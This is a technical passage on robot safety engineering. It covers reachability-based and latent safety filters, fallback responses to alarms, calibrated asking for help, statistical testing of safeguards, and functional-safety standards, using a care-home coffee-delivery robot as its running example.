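$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_{a} V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\}.$$

Here $f(s,a)$ is the state that follows when the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$. $V(s)$ is the smallest margin the robot will reach from $s$ if it always takes the best available action. In the corridor, the best action is to brake as hard as it can without spilling the coffee, so the value is $0.3 - 0.42 = -0.12$ m. A negative value means the robot can no longer avoid failure. With the obstacle 0.6 m ahead, the value would be 0.18 m. A filter based on $V$ allows the policy's action if the predicted next state has a value above a small threshold. Otherwise it substitutes the action that leads to the highest value.

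To compute $V$ exactly, software divides each variable into steps to form a grid, then updates the value at every grid point until the values stop changing. With 100 steps per variable, the grid for a car described by its position and heading has a million points. The grid for an arm with seven joints, each described by an angle and a speed, has $10^{28}$ points, more than any computer could store.

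Engineers can simplify the problem to make a safety filter easier to compute, but the filter then blocks more than it has to. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022), a survey of filters with formal guarantees, describes one method that uses only linear barrier functions, which are easy to compute but overly cautious. The survey also notes that for continuous systems in general, no algorithm can always find the filter that blocks only what it must.

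A neural network can approximate $V$ without a grid. During training, software takes a state, calculates a target from the network's current estimates and adjusts the network towards it:

$$V(s) \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s) + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_{a} V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\}.$$

Because the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, repeated exact updates converge to a single answer. A network only approximates that answer and may be wrong about any particular state, so the proof of safety no longer applies.

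*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) measured this loss on a simulated car simple enough that the exact controller could be computed. The test used 250 starting states from which the exact controller could always avoid an obstacle. A learned controller that received the car's true state avoided it from 246 of them, and one that worked from camera images avoided it from 240.

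### Learning to prevent spills

Nobody can write a formula for the distance between a cup of coffee and a spill, but people can easily recognise a spill in an image. Nakamura and colleagues used this to build latent safety filters, which compute reachability on the features that a world model extracts from images. They demonstrated the method on an arm that picks up an open bag of Skittles:

1. They recorded 1,300 attempts and trained a world model on them. In 1,000 of these the arm moved at random, in 150 it lifted the bag without spilling, and in 150 it spilled sweets.
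2. People labelled the images that showed a spill, and a small network learned the margin $\ell$ from those labels.
3. Software trained the value function and a safety policy entirely on the world model's predictions, so training caused no further spills.
4. In operation, 15 times a second, the world model predicts the result of the proposed action. If the predicted value is too low, the safety policy takes over.

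A latent safety filter uses a world model to predict failure and supplies an action that should prevent it. Monitors such as ReAP and Foresight also predict failure with a world model, but they only raise an alarm.

To test the filter on a policy that would spill often, the researchers trained one to lift the bag by its closed end, using demonstrations with the opening sealed. On open bags, it spilled sweets in 73.4% of 15 runs. With the filter, this fell to 26.4%, or four runs, and in three of those only one Skittle fell out. The filter did not hinder a well-trained policy, which spilled a single Skittle in 15 runs both with and without it.

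In a simulated test, a robot had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. It was allowed to touch and tilt them, so a rule against contact would have been too strict. The filter reduced the share of runs with a toppled block from 36% to 20% and raised safe task success from 64% to 80%. In one recorded 28-step failure, the value function indicated at step 14 that a fall was unavoidable, while the network that recognised fallen blocks responded only at step 28.

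The filter can prevent only the failures that its world model predicts. It still worked when the researchers changed the colour of the Skittles bag or the table covering. But when they replaced the bag with stiffer bags of M&M's, the filter failed to prevent spills with two of the three varieties. Features learned from many images probably carried over to the new bags, but the world model had learned how only one kind of bag moves. A filter trained on a half-full mug could fail in the same way on a full one.

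Switching to the safety policy at the last moment can also interrupt the task. A barrier filter would correct the motion gradually, but it relies on the rate at which $h$ is falling, and a network trained to separate "spilled" from "not spilled" may jump from one output to the other. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) proved in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* that the value function's steepness grows in proportion to the margin's, so a smooth filter needs a smooth margin. Their filter, LatentCBF, completed tasks twice as often as earlier switching filters.

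### Changing the constraint while the robot is in service

A latent safety filter normally protects against one kind of failure, chosen before training. But a care home may need to change the constraint from day to day, for instance to keep the robot from pushing things towards a newly placed vase. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user give the filter a picture of the outcome to avoid.

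The filter measures how similar the current scene is to the picture of the outcome to avoid, and treats similarity above a threshold as failure. General image features work poorly for this comparison, so Agrawal and colleagues trained a small network, the projector, to pick out the features that matter, such as where objects lie on a table. They set the threshold using conformal prediction. For training, they drew random images from the world model's data and treated each in turn as the outcome to avoid.

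AnySafe kept a simulated car safe for 92.4% of starting states, compared with 90.8% for a filter trained on one fixed constraint. But its flexibility made it miss more unsafe states. It classified 8.2% of them as safe, twice the fixed filter's 4.1%. Without the projector, it classified 48% of them as safe.

The researchers then tested AnySafe on a real arm that swept small objects across a table. They replayed 30 recorded sweeps that came close to a forbidden region. With the filter active, objects were inside the region in fewer than 2% of the recorded states. AnySafe also recognised a forbidden region that lay between two others, while three fixed filters, each trained on its own region, missed it. But the user's picture has to resemble images in the world model's training data, so a photograph of a new kind of accident may not work.

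### How many safe actions a filter refuses

A filter can prevent collisions by blocking every motion, so to judge it we also need to know how many safe actions it blocks. Conformal prediction can set the filter's threshold so that, on average, it allows at most a chosen share of hazardous actions, such as 2%. The number of safe actions it then blocks depends on how well its features distinguish safe situations from dangerous ones.

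Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, introduced a measure called overlap for how many safe actions a filter has to refuse. They group similar features and similar actions into cells. The overlap is the share of all safe actions that fall into cells with at least one hazardous action. If a cell contains nine safe actions and one hazardous one, a filter that makes one decision per cell can block the hazard only by refusing all ten. They proved that any such filter has to refuse at least the overlap share of safe actions to block every hazard in the data.

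Researchers compared three filter designs in a simulated maze, where a ball had to reach a goal without touching the walls or a block that changed position between runs. The first design used the features of an ordinary world model. The second added safety labels to the world model's training. The third left the world model unchanged and trained a separate image network only on the safety labels. The filters did not use cells, so they could refuse fewer safe actions than the overlap. All three let through about 2% of hazards.

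| Features used by the filter | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Hazards involving the block passed | Goals reached | Runs ending in contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | – | – | 72% | 48% |
| Ordinary world model | 0.96–0.97 | 30% | 15.3% | 39% | 4% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 0.94–0.96 | 32% | 11.6% | 32% | 1% |
| Separate safety network | 0.44–0.46 | 16% | 2.9% | 72% | 7% |

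The separate network blocked about half as many safe actions as the other two filters, and the ball reached as many goals with it as with no filter. It allowed slightly more contacts than the other filters, partly because they often stopped the ball altogether.

The ordinary world model's features contained almost no information about the block. They barely changed when Mootz and colleagues moved the block and kept everything else the same, although the block was plainly visible in the images. The filter built on this model met the 2% target overall by being strict near walls, but it let through 15.3% of the hazards that the block caused. Developers should therefore measure missed hazards separately for each type, because an average could hide a filter that almost never detects a child.

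The study covers one simulated maze and one world model, so the percentages will differ on real robots. The method needs only recorded actions labelled as safe or hazardous, which makes it practical to repeat elsewhere.

### What the designers proved and what they measured

A proof about a filter holds only under stated conditions, which real robots often don't meet. The table pairs each proof with results from tests where its conditions may not have held.

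| Filter | Proved | Conditions | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | The gripper never touches the obstacle | The VLM names the right object, and the ellipsoids fully enclose it and the gripper | Collisions in 31% of simulated runs with full motion |
| Agarwal's filter | The five ellipsoids never touch the obstacle | A stationary obstacle, exact positions and shapes, and always an action that meets every constraint | Contact in 3 of 16 runs on a real arm |
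| SafeDec | The robot keeps the rule | The motion model and the robot's estimated position are correct | Slightly more broken rules when the researchers added errors of about 1 cm and 1° per step |
| Latent safety filter | Nothing for the trained version | – | Spills in 4 of 15 runs |
| Filters in the maze study | At most a 2% chance of passing a hazardous action | New hazards resemble the calibration ones | 1.8% to 2.1% passed |

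The proof for AEGIS moves the safety problem from control to perception, which is useful because engineers can test perception separately and add its measured error to the margin. As Agarwal says explicitly, the proof does not show that a robot with AEGIS is safe. Agarwal treats the reduction in collisions as an experimental result.

The 2% bound applies to single actions. If a policy proposed ten hazardous actions during a delivery and the filter's errors were independent, at least one would get through with probability $1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 18\%$. Mootz and colleagues also calibrated their filters on random actions, so the bound does not cover a planner's actions, which may be harder to judge.

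Every barrier filter also needs at least one safe action to be available, and there may be none if a child runs in front of a robot carrying hot soup. When no action meets all the constraints, Agarwal's software carries out the policy's original command and records the event. That is acceptable in an experiment, but a robot working near people needs a fallback that its engineers chose in advance.

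## Responding to an alarm

An alarm prevents nothing by itself, so engineers have to choose a fallback for each kind of alarm before the robot enters service.

A robot carrying coffee has several fallbacks. It can slow down, which disrupts the task little and keeps its other options open. It can stop and hold its position, go back the way it came, or retry the step that failed. It can also hand control to a simpler controller, as in the Simplex architecture, or call a carer. The right choice depends on the robot's body as well as the alarm.

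### When cutting the power makes things worse

Machine-safety standards distinguish three kinds of stop. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors at once. A category 1 stop uses the motors' power to brake the machine, then cuts that power. A category 2 stop leaves the power on so that the motors can hold the machine still. A category 0 stop suits a bench saw, but it can injure someone if the machine needs power to stay upright, stay in the air or keep its grip.

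A walking humanoid balances by constantly adjusting its joints, so it falls if its motors shut off. A drone that loses power 10 m up hits the ground 1.4 seconds later at about 50 km/h. A drone can respond to an alarm by hovering instead, but only while its battery lasts, so it also needs somewhere clear to land.

Cutting the power is not always the right response to an alarm. An arm without brakes sags when it loses power, and some grippers open, which would drop a full mug into the resident's lap. Holding still is not always right either. If the arm has pinned someone's hand against a table, it should back away a few centimetres.

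Self-driving cars usually try to pull over when something goes wrong, because a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may be hit from behind. In October 2023, that response harmed a pedestrian in San Francisco. Another car had knocked her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. The robotaxi should have stayed where it was, but its software had misjudged the type of collision.

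### A humanoid that sits down

Agility Robotics encountered the falling problem in its warehouse humanoid, Digit. According to the company's *Built for the Real World*, the third generation of Digit had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but the robot would fall if communication failed. The next version had an onboard safety computer and used a category 1 stop. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that this stop keeps the joints powered until the robot can stop without falling over. Agility still kept its robots behind physical barriers.

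In September 2026, Agility unveiled Digit 5, a humanoid robot it designed to work without barriers. *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans* (Pearl, 2026) quotes the company's announcement that the robot monitors for people and responds by avoiding them, stopping or "assuming a seated position". *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner.

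Agility's robot responds to a person nearby, whether or not anything has gone wrong with the robot. Cameras and other sensors feed a detection system that runs on an Nvidia computer inside the robot. Agility's chief technology officer told Ars Technica that the response varies with the kind of human presence detected. *Андроид Agility Robotics присел при опасном сближении с людьми* (Фокин, 2026) reports that the robot stops or sits when a person is dangerously close. None of these accounts gives the distance, the time the robot takes to sit, or how often it fails to detect someone.

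Sitting down is a sensible response for a robot that weighs 129 kg and stands 1.81 m tall. If its centre of mass is about 1 m up (an illustrative figure), toppling to the floor releases roughly 1,270 joules. Sitting with the centre of mass at 0.5 m halves that energy, shortens the distance over which the robot can fall onto someone, and leaves it in a posture it can probably hold without power. The response does not protect anyone the sensors miss. The first customers will receive the robot in 2027, so there will be no service records before then to show how well it works.

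Sitting down whenever a person comes close would not suit the care-home coffee robot, because it could never hand over a cup. Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, distinguished cooperative safety, where people and robots share a space, from collaborative safety, where they can touch the same object at the same time (Tech Briefs, 2025). Digit 5 is designed for cooperative safety, but the coffee robot would need collaborative safety.

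### Keeping a fallback reachable while a slower model decides

Many alarms concern something unfamiliar that may be harmless. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* gives two examples from Tesla cars. Unlit traffic lights on the back of a truck made the driving system disengage, and pictures of stop signs on billboards caused needless braking. A language model can often work out what such a scene means, but its answer may come too late for a fast-moving machine to respond.

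Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, addressed this delay with a system called AESOP. It works in four steps:

1. Before service, a small language model converts descriptions of ordinary scenes into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar when the descriptions have similar meanings.
2. During operation, the model converts the current scene into an embedding $e_t$, and software compares it with each stored embedding $e_i$. The simplest score is $s_t = -\max_i \frac{e_i^\top e_t}{\lVert e_i\rVert\,\lVert e_t\rVert}$, which is high when nothing in the robot's experience resembles the scene.
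3. If the score passes a threshold, a larger language model receives a description of the scene and a list of fallbacks. It answers that the robot can continue or names the fallback to use.
4. Until the answer arrives, the controller follows a path from which the robot can still reach every fallback on the list.

The fourth step is the main advance. At each moment the controller plans one path to each fallback region $X_R^i$, such as an alternative landing site. It forces the commands $u$ on all these paths to be identical for the $K$ time steps that the language model may need:

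$$u^i_{t+k} = u^j_{t+k} \;\text{ for all } i, j \text{ and } k \le K, \qquad x^i_{t+T+1} \in X_R^i.$$

The second condition requires each path to arrive within the planning horizon $T$. The paths separate only after $K$ steps, so the robot can wait for the answer before committing to a path. In practice it usually slows down.

Suppose the coffee robot is moving at 1.0 m/s when it detects something unfamiliar in the corridor, and its fallback is to set the cup on a table 2 m ahead. It can brake at up to 1.2 m/s² without spilling. To be sure of stopping at the table, it has to slow to about 0.55 m/s if the answer takes 3.1 seconds, or to about 0.35 m/s if the answer could take 4.8 seconds.

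Sinha and colleagues proved that a robot that starts with at least one workable fallback always keeps at least one, and that within $T+1$ steps of the alarm it reaches whichever fallback the model chooses. The proof assumes that the motion model is exact, that the choice of fallback arrives within $K$ steps, and that the robot can stay in each fallback region indefinitely.

They then simulated a delivery drone in 500 scenarios, with an assumed delay of up to 1.5 seconds. AESOP reached the chosen fallback every time. A planner that prepared fallbacks but ignored the delay reached it in 23% of scenarios, and one that started planning only after the danger was known did so in 15%. The drone's average speed was 2.5 m/s, so it could fly almost 4 m in 1.5 seconds, far enough to put a landing site out of reach.

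The 100% figure measures only whether the drone arrived. Sinha and colleagues separately tested whether the model chose well, using written descriptions of unusual scenes that an air taxi might meet.

| Model | Dangerous scenes where it chose a fallback | Harmless scenes where it chose a fallback | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, with reasoning | 82% | 28% | 3.1 s |
| GPT-4, one-word answer | 65% | 6% | – |
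| GPT-4, with reasoning | 89% | 10% | 18.9 s |

The most accurate option took more than twelve times as long as the simulation allowed. Newer models are probably faster and more accurate, and judges that give one-word answers, such as RoboJev, respond in well under a second. But in these tests, GPT-4 without reasoning missed a quarter of the dangerous scenes it would otherwise have caught.

The fast check took about 0.05 seconds on a computer small enough for a drone. Given enough examples of ordinary objects and situations, it spotted anomalies more accurately than GPT-4, even with an embedding model of only 110 million parameters. The check's threshold is less satisfactory. Sinha and colleagues set it at the 95th percentile of individual ordinary observations, so at 20 checks a second it would flag about one ordinary observation per second, although these would tend to come in clusters.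 Each cluster would cause a slowdown and a query to the larger model, which is tolerable only if clusters are rare.

*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes FORTRESS, a system that does its slow reasoning before an alarm. During normal operation, models that take both images and text work in the background to identify possible fallback destinations and predict what could go wrong. When an alarm comes, a planner quickly finds a route to one of those destinations that avoids areas made dangerous by what is in them. Engineers therefore don't have to list fallback sites in advance, and the robot doesn't have to wait for a long answer. On synthetic tests and data from a four-legged robot, FORTRESS classified situations as safe or unsafe more accurately than slow models queried at the moment of the alarm. It also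 improved safety in simulation and on a real drone. However, a destination that was clear when the models examined it can fill with people a few seconds later, so the robot still needs a fast check on the way there.

### Asking before acting

If a resident asks a robot for "my cup" and there are two cups on the counter, the robot can resolve the ambiguity by asking which one, but not by slowing down. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, which uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask.

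In KnowNo, a language model writes several possible next actions as a multiple-choice list, with a final option for "none of these". It then assigns a probability to each option, and KnowNo keeps those whose probability exceeds a threshold. If only one option remains, the robot carries it out, and if several remain, the robot asks a person to choose.

Engineers set the threshold using past instructions whose right answers they know. With 99 such instructions and a target of 90%, they rank the probabilities that the model gave to the right answers and use the tenth lowest as the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.20. If the model gives the blue cup 0.48 and the white cup 0.41, both meet the threshold, so the robot asks which one to fetch. If it gives the blue cup 0.91 and the white cup 0.05, the robot fetches the blue one. On average, the right answer will be among the options that meet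 the threshold at least 90% of the time, provided that new instructions resemble the old ones.

In simulated and real-robot tests, KnowNo met its success targets with 10% to 24% less human help than the methods it was compared with. Its guarantee covers only the choice of action, so the robot could still pick the right cup and drop it. KnowNo also doesn't detect danger. If someone clearly asks the robot to give scalding coffee to a sleeping resident, the robot would not ask for help, because only one action is plausible.

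Later work tried to reduce unnecessary questions. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) gives the model worked examples of reasoning about similar instructions, which leaves fewer options above the threshold. By November 2026, Dong and colleagues listed asking for help among the ordinary choices of a robot run by a general-purpose model, alongside continuing, retrying, replanning and stopping. A general-purpose model that decides when to ask has no guarantee like KnowNo's unless its developers calibrate it. Developers should also avoid treating a low help rate as a success in itself, because a robot that goes without help it needs may become less safe, as Gao and colleagues point out.

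### Retrying and learned recovery

Retrying a missed grasp can work if the robot failed by chance, but not if the failure has a lasting cause, such as a handle it can't reach. Suppose a policy succeeds 80% of the time, and half its failures have a lasting cause. Of 100 attempts, 20 fail. One retry fixes 8 of those failures and a second fixes fewer than 2 more, but no number of retries can fix the 10 with a lasting cause. One or two retries are therefore usually enough before the robot tries something else.

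A failure can also change the scene so that the original plan no longer works, for example when the robot has knocked the cup over. Most training data shows only successful attempts, so the policy has no examples of how to recover. In *FailSafe*, Lin, Duan and colleagues (2025) generated the missing examples in simulation, using software that causes failures during a task and pairs each with a motion that corrects it. They trained a VLM with 7 billion parameters on these pairs to monitor an arm, recognise a failure and output a corrective motion.

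This model raised the average success rates of three VLAs (π0-FAST, OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT) on several simulated tasks by up to 22.6%. It also worked with other camera positions and another type of arm. The result is promising for misaligned grasps and similar errors, but it comes from simulation, where the arm can fail without consequence. A real robot should pass every recovery motion through its safety filter, because the learned model that generates the motion may have misread the scene. Recovery also cannot undo harm that has already happened, such as a spill on someone's hand.

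### Handing over to a person

People need time to understand a situation before they can take over. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), 26 drivers in a simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when asked to do so in non-emergency conditions. *Transition to Manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after taking the wheel.

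At 30 m/s, a car covers about 770 m in 25.7 seconds, so a person can't be the fallback for a hazard that develops within seconds. The machine has to reach a state it can hold safely for a minute or more before it calls for help. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a handheld pendant that lets a worker stop a Digit 5 at once. The pendant is useful if the worker is already watching the robot, but for the same reason it can't replace the robot's own detection of people.

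False alarms slow people down further, and the best evidence for this comes from hospitals. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) examined 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms in intensive care and judged 88.8% of them false. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) found that nurses in a children's hospital responded more slowly after a period with many alarms that had needed no action. Almost three in four alarms from the care-home monitor in the earlier base-rate calculation were false, so it could well have the same effect. Engineers can reduce the number of alarms staff receive by having the robot first slow down, check again and retry, and call a person only if the problem remains.

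The number of machines that one person can supervise depends on how often they need help and for how long. In November 2023, Cruise said its robotaxis received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time and that it had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. If 20 cars each need help 3% of the time, two or more will need it at once about 12% of the time, assuming their requests are independent. Sharing assistants across a larger fleet reduces the queue: with ten assistants for 200 cars, there would be more requests than assistants only about 4% of the time.

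A single event can cause machines across a fleet to request help at the same time. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but many cars sent requests for a person to confirm that it was safe to go. The requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Staffing for an average day would not have prevented this, so each machine needs a safe action to take when nobody answers.

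A robot also needs a fallback for lost communication. In August 2023, about ten Cruise cars stopped in San Francisco's North Beach district and blocked traffic. The company blamed a mobile network overloaded by a music festival. Like the early Digit robots that fell when their link to the safety controller failed, these cars depended on a connection when they most needed a fallback. Engineers can test for this by disconnecting the machine during each stage of a task and checking where it comes to rest.

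### Choosing a response

The table applies these findings to the coffee robot and similar machines. The first response has to work without a network connection or human help. If several alarms sound at once, the robot should deal first with the one that leaves the least time before harm.

| Alarm | First response | If the problem continues | Avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person unexpectedly close | Slow down, then stop; a humanoid may sit | Wait, or retreat if the way is clear | Cutting power to a standing humanoid |
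| Unexpected contact force | Stop pushing and back away slightly | Call a person | Holding position against a trapped hand |
| Cup slipping | Tighten the grip and move the cup away from people | Set it down on the nearest surface | A hard stop, or opening the gripper |
| Unfamiliar scene, no immediate danger | Slow enough to keep a fallback reachable, and query a slower model | Take the fallback | Continuing at full speed while waiting |
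| Several plausible meanings of an instruction | Wait somewhere safe and ask | Leave the task undone | Guessing |
| Missed grasp or no progress | Return to a familiar position and retry once or twice | Try a learned recovery motion, then call a person | Unlimited retries |
| Camera failure or erratic commands | Switch to a simpler controller that uses other sensors | Make a controlled stop | A fallback that needs the failed camera |
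| Lost connection or no reply from an operator | Finish the current motion safely and park out of the way | Stay parked until someone arrives | Waiting in a doorway or traffic lane |
| Drone fault in flight | Hover if it can still control its position | Land at a clear site chosen in advance | Cutting the motors in the air |

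## Testing a safeguard and getting it accepted for safety use

Even after choosing a sensible response to every alarm, engineers have to test whether their safeguard prevents injuries by comparing the same machine with and without it. If people's safety will depend on the safeguard, they also have to convince an assessor, who will apply rules written mostly for switches, relays and conventional software.

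### Running the machine with and without the safeguard

Engineers could test the coffee robot with a padded dummy instead of a resident and lukewarm water instead of coffee. They would freeze the policy, the safeguard and its thresholds, choose several hundred starting situations, and run each one twice, once with the safeguard active and once with it only recording what it would have done. A simulator can give both runs the same random numbers, so they are identical until the first intervention. Real runs always differ a little, so engineers should mix the two conditions in random order. If they finished one condition before starting the other, a gripper that wore out during the week could make the second look worse.

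Half of the situations are ordinary deliveries. In the other half, engineers inject a fault, such as a frozen camera image, a late motor command, a loosened grip or a dummy that leans forward. These can come from the hazard table. The timing should vary, because freezing the camera in an empty corridor tests very little. Engineers should also inject some faults into the safeguard itself, for example by crashing its software or delaying its images by half a second.

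Injected faults can be easier to catch than natural ones. FoMo-FD, the surgical monitor, was about nine times as likely to miss a failure the policy produced by itself as one researchers caused on purpose. Engineers should therefore report results for natural failures separately.

The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Measure | Safeguard only recording | Safeguard active |
|---|---|---|
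| Spills on the dummy in 300 deliveries with a fault | 60 | 9 |
| Ordinary deliveries completed, out of 300 | 291 | 279 |
| Interventions per hour of ordinary deliveries | – | 4.5 |
| Time from fault to safe state, median and slowest 5% | – | 0.9 s and over 2.6 s |
| Interventions after which the robot finished without help | – | 60% |

There were 51 fewer spills with the safeguard, but it may also have caused some. Comparing the paired runs would show whether it did. Suppose 54 situations led to a spill only without the safeguard and three only with it. Those three might be hard stops that threw the water out of the cup, which engineers could correct by making the braking gentler.

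The success rate in ordinary runs fell from 97% to 93%. With 300 runs in each condition, the true loss could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 7.5 percentage points. Whether this loss is acceptable depends on how often faults occur in service. If one delivery in 500 has such a fault, then over 1,000 deliveries the safeguard would prevent an average of 0.34 spills but cause 40 deliveries to fail, or roughly 120 failed deliveries for each spill prevented. That could be acceptable for scalding coffee but not for biscuits. Fewer deliveries would fail if the robot recovered more often after an intervention.

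Engineers should report the slowest delays as well as the median, because a robot with a median delay of 0.9 seconds may still have taken three seconds in one run. They should compare each delay with the time available for that hazard.

Or's proposed evaluation compares safeguards by their individual decisions as well as by task success. For each proposed action, the test software records the observations, the estimated state, the constraints in force, the evidence, the decision and any fallback. An approval counts as a silent failure if the action was unsafe or if the evidence was too weak to justify approving it. For example, if the camera freezes and the safeguard lets the robot drive on, the approval is a silent failure even if the corridor happens to be empty. A test that counted only accidents would miss it. Counting these failures makes each hour of testing more informative, because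 bad approvals that happen to cause no harm are more common than injuries.

### Why replaying recordings is not enough

Testing a safeguard on recordings costs much less than testing it on a moving robot, and many published detection rates come from recordings. But a recording shows only what happened without the safeguard. Suppose a delivery robot passes through a doorway ten seconds into a recording, and a child runs through behind it two seconds later. A safeguard that slowed the robot at eight seconds could leave it in the doorway when the child arrives. A test on the recording would count that alarm as a harmless false alarm, because the recorded delivery ended safely.

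An intervention also changes what the policy does next. The AEGIS-style filter that kept π0.5 from hitting an obstacle also made it fail most of its tasks. Replaying the unfiltered runs could not have shown this. In *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe the same feedback in attacks on robots, where a small error at one step can alter the next observation and grow over a long task. They argue that a detection rate alone is not enough to evaluate a defence.

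A detection rate also leaves out what happens after detection. If a monitor detects 90% of dangerous failures, 80% of those alarms come in time, and the response works in 85% of those cases, the safeguard prevents harm in $0.90 \times 0.80 \times 0.85 \approx 61\%$ of dangerous failures.

Recordings are still useful for rejecting weak detectors, setting thresholds, and checking that an update still catches the failures the old version caught. The results hold only up to the first intervention. To test what happens after that, engineers need a simulator that responds to the robot, or the robot itself. They should also repeat a sample of the simulated runs on the real machine, because simulators can be wrong in ways that matter, as were the learned world models in *WorldFailBench*.

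### What a test without failures can show

Suppose the robot completes 300 independent trials without causing harm. The true rate could still be above zero. To find the highest rate $p$ that is reasonably compatible with this result, engineers solve

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05,$$

which gives $p \approx 1\%$. If the true rate were any higher, a clean run of 300 would happen less than 5% of the time. A convenient approximation for the 95% upper bound is $3/n$, where $n$ is the number of trials without a failure.

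The same reasoning applies to hours of operation. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. Setting this to 0.05 gives $T \approx 3/\lambda$. To show a rate below one per million hours, engineers need about three million hours without a dangerous failure. One robot running day and night would take 342 years, and 100 robots would take 3.4 years. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. A new version of the policy would restart the count, unless engineers could show that the old hours still apply.

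Fault injection can shorten the test. The rate of dangerous failures is roughly the rate of faults multiplied by the share that the safeguard misses. If a fault occurs once per 1,000 hours and the safeguard passes all 300 fault tests, it misses at most about 1% of faults, which means at most about one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. Lowering that limit to one per million hours takes about 3,000 tests, which a robot could do in weeks. But this relies on a good estimate of how often faults occur and on the injected faults being realistic. If the safeguard misses natural faults nine times as often as injected ones, as FoMo-FD did, the true rate could be nine times the calculated limit.

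The trials also have to be independent. If engineers run 30 deliveries in each of ten rooms, a lighting problem in one room could affect all 30 deliveries there. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of trials per room and $\rho$ is the correlation between trials in the same room. With a correlation of 0.2, the 300 trials count as only about 44 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 6.6%. The engineers would learn more from testing in ten more rooms than from running another 300 deliveries in the same ten.

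### When two safeguards miss the same danger

Developers may try to avoid long tests by combining two moderately good safeguards. If each misses 10% of dangerous situations and their misses are independent, the pair misses only $0.10 \times 0.10 = 1\%$.

A shared camera breaks that assumption. Let $c$ be the share of dangerous situations in which glare or an obstruction blinds both safeguards, and let $m$ be each one's miss rate in the remaining situations. Then

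$$P(\text{both miss}) = c + (1-c)\,m^2.$$

Suppose $c$ is 6%. For each safeguard to miss 10% overall, $m$ must be about 4.3%. Adding the second safeguard then reduces the misses from 10% to 6.2% instead of to 1%.

Two VLMs fine-tuned from the same base model may both fail to recognise a glass door, even if each has its own camera. Different models also share many errors. In *FailBench*'s three-model vote, all three were wrong together about three times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent.

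Engineers can measure how often two safeguards fail together by presenting both with the same dangerous situations and counting the ones that both miss. To show that joint misses are below 1%, they need to test about 300 dangerous situations without seeing one. They should also inject faults into everything the safeguards share, for instance by covering the camera, dimming the lights or interrupting the power. A force sensor and a camera are a better pair than two cameras, because glare can affect both cameras but doesn't affect a force sensor.

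### Functional safety and performance levels

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on a control system acting correctly. Engineers divide it into safety functions, such as "stop the arm within 0.3 seconds when someone comes within 0.9 m". ISO 13849-1, a widely used standard for machinery, grades the reliability of each safety function from performance level a, the lowest, to e. Level d, common for industrial robots, means less than one dangerous failure per million hours, and level e means less than one per ten million.

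For ordinary hardware, engineers calculate these figures instead of testing for millions of hours, because they know from long experience how often a part such as a relay fails. Suppose a robot has two relays that can each cut the power, each one sticks once in 100,000 hours, and a self-test finds a stuck relay within an hour. If the relays fail independently, the chance that both stick in the same hour is one in ten billion. The main danger is then an event that disables both, such as a voltage surge, so the standard also requires protection against common causes.

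Conventional software does not wear out, so the standards rely on careful development. Programmers write down what the software must do, reviewers compare the code with that description, and testers check every requirement.

A learned detector fits both approaches badly. Nobody can specify a person in terms of pixels, and a reviewer can learn almost nothing about what the network will miss by reading its weights. Its errors are also systematic, unlike the random failure of a relay that sticks. If the detector fails to recognise someone in a dark coat on a dark sofa, it may do so every time, and a second copy will fail too. Retraining the network to fix that error can introduce others.

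A performance level may also describe only the computer. Suppose a detector runs on hardware that meets level d but misses one in every 1,000 people who approach. If people approach the robot ten times an hour, it misses someone every 100 hours on average. If every miss were dangerous, the rate of dangerous failures would be 10,000 times the limit for level d, even though the computer worked perfectly. Buyers should therefore ask whether a certificate covers the hardware, the software that runs on it, or the detection of people.

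### Standards for robots and for AI

ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025. Part 1 is for companies that make robots and part 2 is for those that install them. The revision sets functional-safety requirements for individual functions, whereas the 2011 edition relied mostly on one general level. The new edition has little guidance on learned safety functions and covers only industrial sites. The maker of a care-home robot would use ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots.

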